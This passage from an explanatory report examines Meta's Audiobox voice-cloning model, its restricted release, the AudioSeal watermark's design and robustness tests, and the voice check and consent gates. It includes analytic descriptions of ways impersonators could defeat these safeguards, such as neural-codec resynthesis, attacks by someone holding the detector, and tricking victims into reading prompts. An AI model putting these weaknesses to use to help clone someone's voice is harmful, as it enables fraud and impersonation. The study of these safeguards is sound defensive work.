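This answer does not show whether Meta had permission to use the recordings. "Publicly available" can describe a recording whose copyright has expired, but also a podcast that anyone can hear online, even though its makers usually still own the copyright and its speakers never agreed to help train a voice generator. Meta had been more specific about Voicebox, which it trained on public-domain audiobooks. Audiobox used a wider mix of speech, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whose voices Meta had used. Artists and publishers were suing several AI companies over training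 data at the time, so Meta had a legal motive to say little, but its answer is not evidence that it did anything unlawful.

### The case for keeping the model closed

The main argument for restriction is that a developer cannot take back a published model. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model indefinitely on their own computer and remove its safeguards. Meta could require a voice check because it controlled the website that ran the demo, but someone with a private copy could skip that step. Meta could also end access to the demo by switching it off, which it did in or before February 2026. The research licence was a compromise, since any institution with a copy could have leaked it, but a short list of recipients kept that risk small.

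The possible harms also go well beyond bank fraud. Sony AI's *Not My Voice* identifies five recurring patterns in incidents with speech generators: consumer fraud, clones of voice actors, fake recordings of politicians, recreations of dead people, and large-scale swatting, in which a caller reports an invented emergency to send armed police to someone's home. A changing prompt doesn't protect a dead person's family if the model is available without it. Swatting requires only a convincing voice, not a clone, and Audiobox could make new voices from a description.

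### The case against

The restricted release made it hard to check Meta's results. Outsiders could not run Audiobox on recordings they chose, and the demo was not practical for testing thousands of clips. They could try to rebuild the model from the paper, but without the same training data they could not tell whether a different score came from the method or the data. The figures for voice similarity and sound quality therefore rest on Meta's own tests. Meta also decided who could study the model's dangers, an awkward position for a developer even if it chooses fairly.

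Meta did publish a scoring model, Audiobox Aesthetics, and independent tests revealed more of its weaknesses than Meta's own tests had. Audiobox may have had similar weaknesses, but researchers without a licence had no way to look for them. Publishing Audiobox Aesthetics carried far less risk, however, because a program that scores audio can't impersonate anybody.

The other objection is that similar tools would spread whatever Meta did. VentureBeat noted at the launch that start-ups such as ElevenLabs had already raised tens of millions of dollars for voice cloning, and predicted that Meta or someone else would soon offer commercial versions of Audiobox's features.

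### Voice cloning in 2026

That prediction was right. On 23 September 2026, Google released two speech models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS, to developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that users can describe a new voice in words or recreate an existing one from a 30-second recording. Both were among Audiobox's main functions, and Google sells them as tools for making products.

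| | Audiobox demo (2023) | Gemini 3.8 TTS (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Non-commercial research demo | Games, audiobooks, dubbing, voice agents |
| Languages | English | Over 100 |
| Check before cloning | User reads a changing prompt aloud | Voice's owner records consent, and Google matches it to the sample |
| Marking of output | Inaudible watermark | Inaudible watermark, plus content credentials for cloned voices |
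| Where cloning was unavailable | Illinois and Texas | Europe |

Content credentials are a record of a file's origin that travels with the file, in a format called C2PA. Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, also says that a project can keep 200 custom voices and that Google deletes any unused for a year. Loupia (2026) reports the exclusion of Europe in *Gemini 3.8*, an article for the French technology site Clubic.

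Google's consent rule is stricter than Meta's in one way, because the speaker has to agree to the cloning and not just be present. But someone who had already cloned the speaker's voice with another tool could try to fake the consent recording with the clone, and Google's comparison of the two voices might well accept it.

Until recently, some companies required much less proof of consent than Meta. Speechify, which sells voice cloning to developers, used to accept a name and an email address as evidence that a speaker had agreed. Since September 2026, almost three years after the Audiobox demo opened, it has required the speaker to read out a phrase it issues, a check similar to Meta's. Speechify called cloning without such a check a safety liability and gave customers less than its usual 12 months to switch. Voices cloned under the old rule still work.

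Developers can also download open voice-cloning models, where safeguards are up to whoever runs the model. *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "consent gate" that requires the speaker to read a newly generated sentence of about 20 words that names the model and gives permission, preferably straight into a microphone so that nobody can upload an old recording. Some systems can copy a voice from a single sentence, so the same recording can serve as both consent and sample. The gate works well for developers who want to behave responsibly, but a fraudster with a copy of an open model can remove it.

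So Meta's restrictions did not keep voice cloning away from the public for long, and they probably did little to protect society as a whole. But the spread of similar tools gives only limited support to the case for publishing Audiobox. Google and Speechify offer cloning as a service, much as Meta did with its demo, and can tighten the rules or cut off a user. If Meta had published the weights in 2023, it would have released a strong model without any such control, at a time when there were fewer alternatives. Meta could have met much of the scientific objection without publishing the weights, for example by letting independent laboratories run their own tests on its servers and publish whatever they found.

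## How far could the watermark and the voice check prevent impersonation?

Meta's voice check made it harder to give the demo somebody else's voice for cloning, and the watermark let a detector recognise speech that Audiobox had produced. In Meta's test, the watermark survived ordinary editing almost every time, but Meta published no comparable results for the voice check. Neither safeguard affected voices cloned with other tools.

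### Which watermark Audiobox used

Vyas and colleagues tested a "Seamless Watermark", named after a Meta project on speech translation and called SeamlessWM in that project's paper, *Seamless* (2023). Three of the project's researchers, Robin San Roman, Pierre Fernandez and Hady Elsahar, then led the work on AudioSeal, Meta's public audio watermark. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in January, a month after the Audiobox demo opened, presented AudioSeal as a new method with much the same design as SeamlessWM. In June 2024, Meta (2024) wrote that speech from Audiobox carried "similar watermarks" to AudioSeal. AudioSeal therefore gives a good idea of how Audiobox's watermark worked, but a less reliable idea of how well it worked.

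### How AudioSeal marks and detects speech

AudioSeal consists of two neural networks trained together: a generator that makes the watermark and a detector that looks for it. Each training example goes through four steps.

1. The generator receives one second of speech, which at 16 kHz is a list of 16,000 numbers called samples. It outputs a faint signal of the same length, and the program adds the two together.
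2. The program picks five stretches of a tenth of a second each. In 40 per cent of cases it restores the original speech there, in 20 per cent it inserts silence, in 20 per cent it inserts another recording, and otherwise it changes nothing. This teaches the detector where a watermark starts and stops.
3. The program edits the audio, for example by adding noise or an echo. It more often chooses edits that the detector handles badly.
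4. The detector gives every sample a score from 0 (no watermark) to 1 (watermark). Training adjusts both networks to make the scores more accurate and the watermark harder to hear.

To keep the watermark inaudible, San Roman and colleagues used the fact that people don't notice a quiet sound while a louder one plays at a similar pitch. Training compares the loudness of the watermark and the speech in each short window and frequency band, and penalises the watermark most where it stands out. This lets the generator hide a fairly strong signal under the speech. By the two papers' measurements, the speech has about 400 times as much energy as an AudioSeal watermark and about 6,000 times as much as a SeamlessWM watermark. Listeners still gave AudioSeal's marked clips 77 points out of 100 and the originals 80, a gap within the margin of error.

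The software judges a whole clip by averaging the detector's scores and flags the clip if the average exceeds 0.5. This could miss a small insertion. If one second of a ten-second recording is synthetic and every score is right, the average is 0.1. The individual scores would still reveal the inserted second, which matters because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. San Roman and colleagues measured how closely the detected stretch overlapped the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. They report 0.99 in the main text and 0.80 in an appendix, both far above the 0.35 for WavMark, a rival watermark.

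AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels, so that a developer can tell which version of a model made a clip. When there were 10,000 possible versions and the clips had been edited in a range of ways, it identified the right version for 56 per cent of clips. SeamlessWM, as *Seamless* describes it, carried no message. A watermark without one can at most show that one of Meta's systems made the audio and can't identify the user, although Vyas and colleagues wrote in the announcement that any Audiobox audio could be "accurately traced to its origin".

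### What Meta's test covered

Vyas and colleagues tested the watermark against 11 kinds of edit: three kinds of filter, two kinds of noise, echo, smoothing, resampling, raised volume, lowered volume and changes in speed. The detector missed at most 0.3 per cent of marked clips and wrongly flagged at most 0.1 per cent of unmarked ones.

These are edits people make when they clean up a recording or mix it into a video. In the introduction to their paper, Vyas and colleagues refer to "adversarial perturbation", which normally means a change designed to fool a detector, and in the announcement they wrote that bad actors would find it extremely difficult to bypass detection. The test does not support such a strong claim. SeamlessWM's developers had trained the detector on the same 11 edits used in the test. The list also leaves out MP3 and other compression, which websites and messaging apps routinely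 apply.

The SeamlessWM watermark was still clearly more reliable than the classifier Meta had built to recognise Voicebox's output. Both could tell unprocessed real recordings from Voicebox speech without error. When the researchers also passed the real recordings through a network that rebuilds speech, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 70 and 91 per cent, while the watermark's stayed at 100 per cent. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise traces of processing, which real speech can also contain.

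### A small error rate on a large platform

San Roman and colleagues use the example of a platform that checks a billion clips a day. If none of the clips has a watermark and the false positive rate is 0.001, the highest rate in the Audiobox test, the detector wrongly flags

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 clips a day.

Suppose users also upload 100,000 marked clips, and the detector catches 99.7 per cent of them. That adds 99,700 correct flags to the million false ones, so only about one flagged clip in eleven has a watermark. The platform could reduce false flags by setting a stricter threshold, but it would miss more marked clips. It could also treat a flag as a reason to examine a clip more closely rather than as proof.

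Detection speed also matters at this scale. AudioSeal's detector took about 3 milliseconds to check an unmarked clip, while WavMark's took 1.7 seconds, mainly because it has to search repeatedly for the start of its message. Most uploads have no watermark, so a platform would spend most of its computing time on unmarked clips.

### Who should have the detector?

San Roman and colleagues also attacked their own watermark, varying how much the attacker knew. An attacker with a copy of the detector raised its error rate by around 80 per cent while the speech still sounded good. Attackers without a copy had to damage the audio badly to raise it by 50 per cent. San Roman and colleagues concluded that developers can publish the training code but should keep the detector's weights secret.

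If the detector is secret, a journalist or a bank can't use it to check a suspicious recording. *Seamless* describes the SeamlessWM detector as released. But a year later, *Speech Watermarking with Discrete Intermediate Representations* (2024) reported that neither the trained models nor the code was available, so its researchers had to build their own version for comparison. It is unclear whether anyone outside Meta could ever check a clip for Audiobox's watermark.

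In June 2024 Meta released AudioSeal's model and training code under a licence that allows commercial use. AudioSeal is now part of Meta Seal, a collection that also covers images, video and text. Meta offers the collection with open weights under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone can therefore use AudioSeal, but attackers also get the detector that its developers advised keeping secret. A company can avoid this by training its own pair of networks with the published code and not sharing the detector.

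### How often AudioSeal survived in later tests

The open release let other researchers test AudioSeal. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarks against 109 kinds and strengths of distortion, and none survived them all. AudioSeal was among the four that best withstood common changes such as noise and MP3 compression, often keeping more than 80 per cent of its message bits, where guessing would get 50. After playback through a loudspeaker and re-recording, its message was close to unreadable. That is a concern for phone scams, although Wen and colleagues used only five clips per watermark. They also scored the message rather than AudioSeal's separate output for whether a watermark is present, which may hold up better.

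Conventional compression does little damage to AudioSeal watermarks. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that AudioSeal's official version recognised all marked clips after MP3 and AAC compression. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports that 98 to 100 per cent of AudioSeal's message bits were correct after compression and decompression.

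Results are much worse for neural codecs such as Encodec, which can lose a faint added signal when they rebuild the sound. In the *Latent Audio Watermarking* tests, AudioSeal recognised 55 to 91 per cent of marked clips after one neural codec and none after a second. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that the watermark survived one neural codec but not four others.

Some of the better detection rates are also misleading. According to *KeyBound* (2026), AudioSeal's detector flagged 85 per cent of marked clips after Encodec compression, but it also flagged 58 per cent of unmarked clips compressed the same way. With a threshold strict enough to keep false positives at the intended level, it flagged only 9 per cent of the marked clips. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports that after eight rounds of Encodec, the detector flagged 46 to 75 per cent of unmarked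 synthetic speech, while three rival detectors flagged at most 2.5 per cent. Few recordings go through eight rounds, but a politician could, for example, use such a false alarm to disown a genuine recording.

San Roman and colleagues had reported 98 per cent detection after Encodec, with 1 per cent false positives. Part of the difference is probably that they chose the best threshold for each edit, whereas a platform doesn't know how a clip has been edited and has to use one threshold for all clips.

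Meta's engineers found a related problem when they adapted audio watermarks to short-form video, which a platform may compress more than once. After two rounds of compression, the detector was 53.5 per cent accurate, little better than guessing, for watermarks made at a sampling rate of 48 kHz. Accuracy rose to 90.5 per cent for watermarks made at 16 kHz, because these stay in the lower frequencies, which compression preserves better.

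All these results concern AudioSeal or Meta's later work. No independent test of the watermark in Audiobox itself seems to exist.

### Why a missing watermark proves little

Even a perfect detector for Meta's watermark could not show that a recording is real, because other voice generators need not use that watermark. Some add a different one, and others add none. *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) notes that Resemble AI's speech generator Chatterbox adds a watermark called Perth by default, which Meta's detector was not built to find. San Roman and colleagues cite the fake recording of Joe Biden that urged American voters to stay at home in January 2024. ElevenLabs banned an account over the recording, so it apparently came from that company's service, and a check for Meta's watermark would have found nothing.

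Wen and colleagues point out that marking at the source works only if every generator takes part, and they doubt this is practical on a large scale. Governments may require participation. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) lists China, the European Union and California among the places with new rules on watermarking. Such rules should increase the share of synthetic speech that is watermarked, since large companies will mostly comply, but a fraudster who runs an open model at home can ignore them.

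Audiobox had the same weakness on a small scale, because SeamlessWM adds its signal in a separate step after the audio is generated. An institution with a licensed copy of the model could probably have skipped that step.

### What the voice check did

The voice check was Meta's attempt to block impersonators before they could clone a voice. Anyone adding a voice to the demo had to read a prompt aloud, and the prompt changed at short, regular intervals. Vyas and colleagues compared the check to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

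An old voicemail from a colleague would not contain the words on the screen, so someone trying to clone the colleague's voice would have to piece them together from other recordings, which would probably take longer than the prompt stayed valid. This was a sensible obstacle, because old recordings are the easiest way to get another person's voice, and many people have hours of speech online in videos and podcasts.

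It is unknown how well the voice check worked. Judging it would require knowing how often it accepted somebody else's voice and how often it rejected people reading their own prompt. Meta's announcement and the main text of the research paper give neither figure. The paper's section on responsible AI covers the watermark but not the voice check, so Meta's word is the only support for the claim that the check made impersonation "extremely difficult".

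An impersonator could get around the voice check by tricking the victim into reading the prompt, perhaps as a favour or in a fake job interview. They could also use another cloning tool to read the prompt in the victim's voice as soon as it appeared, though anyone able to do that already had a clone and gained little from a second one. The check also didn't stop someone from typing a description of a voice and retrying until the result resembled a particular person, although Audiobox's descriptions were too coarse for a close copy.

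### Asking for consent

Reading a random prompt shows that a speaker is present, but the speaker may not know what the recording is for. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, published in October 2025 by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describes a consent gate that addresses this by including a sentence of consent in the prompt. In the demo, a language model adds a second sentence about an everyday topic, such as the weather, to cover a wider range of speech sounds. A speech recogniser compares the spoken words with the text, and the cloning model starts only if they match.

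Requiring people to say aloud that they agree to have their voice cloned would make it harder to trick them, and would leave a record of what they agreed to. But the recogniser checks the words, not who is speaking, and the article calls this check "not foolproof" because another speech generator could produce the sentence.

The consent recording is also the sample used for cloning, so a fraudster who reads the sentence gets only a clone of their own voice. The article suggests a variant that clones from other recordings once the speaker has agreed. That variant would need to compare the voice giving consent with the voice in those recordings, or one person could consent for another. The article mentions such a comparison as a possible future addition, along with checks on where and when a recording was made.
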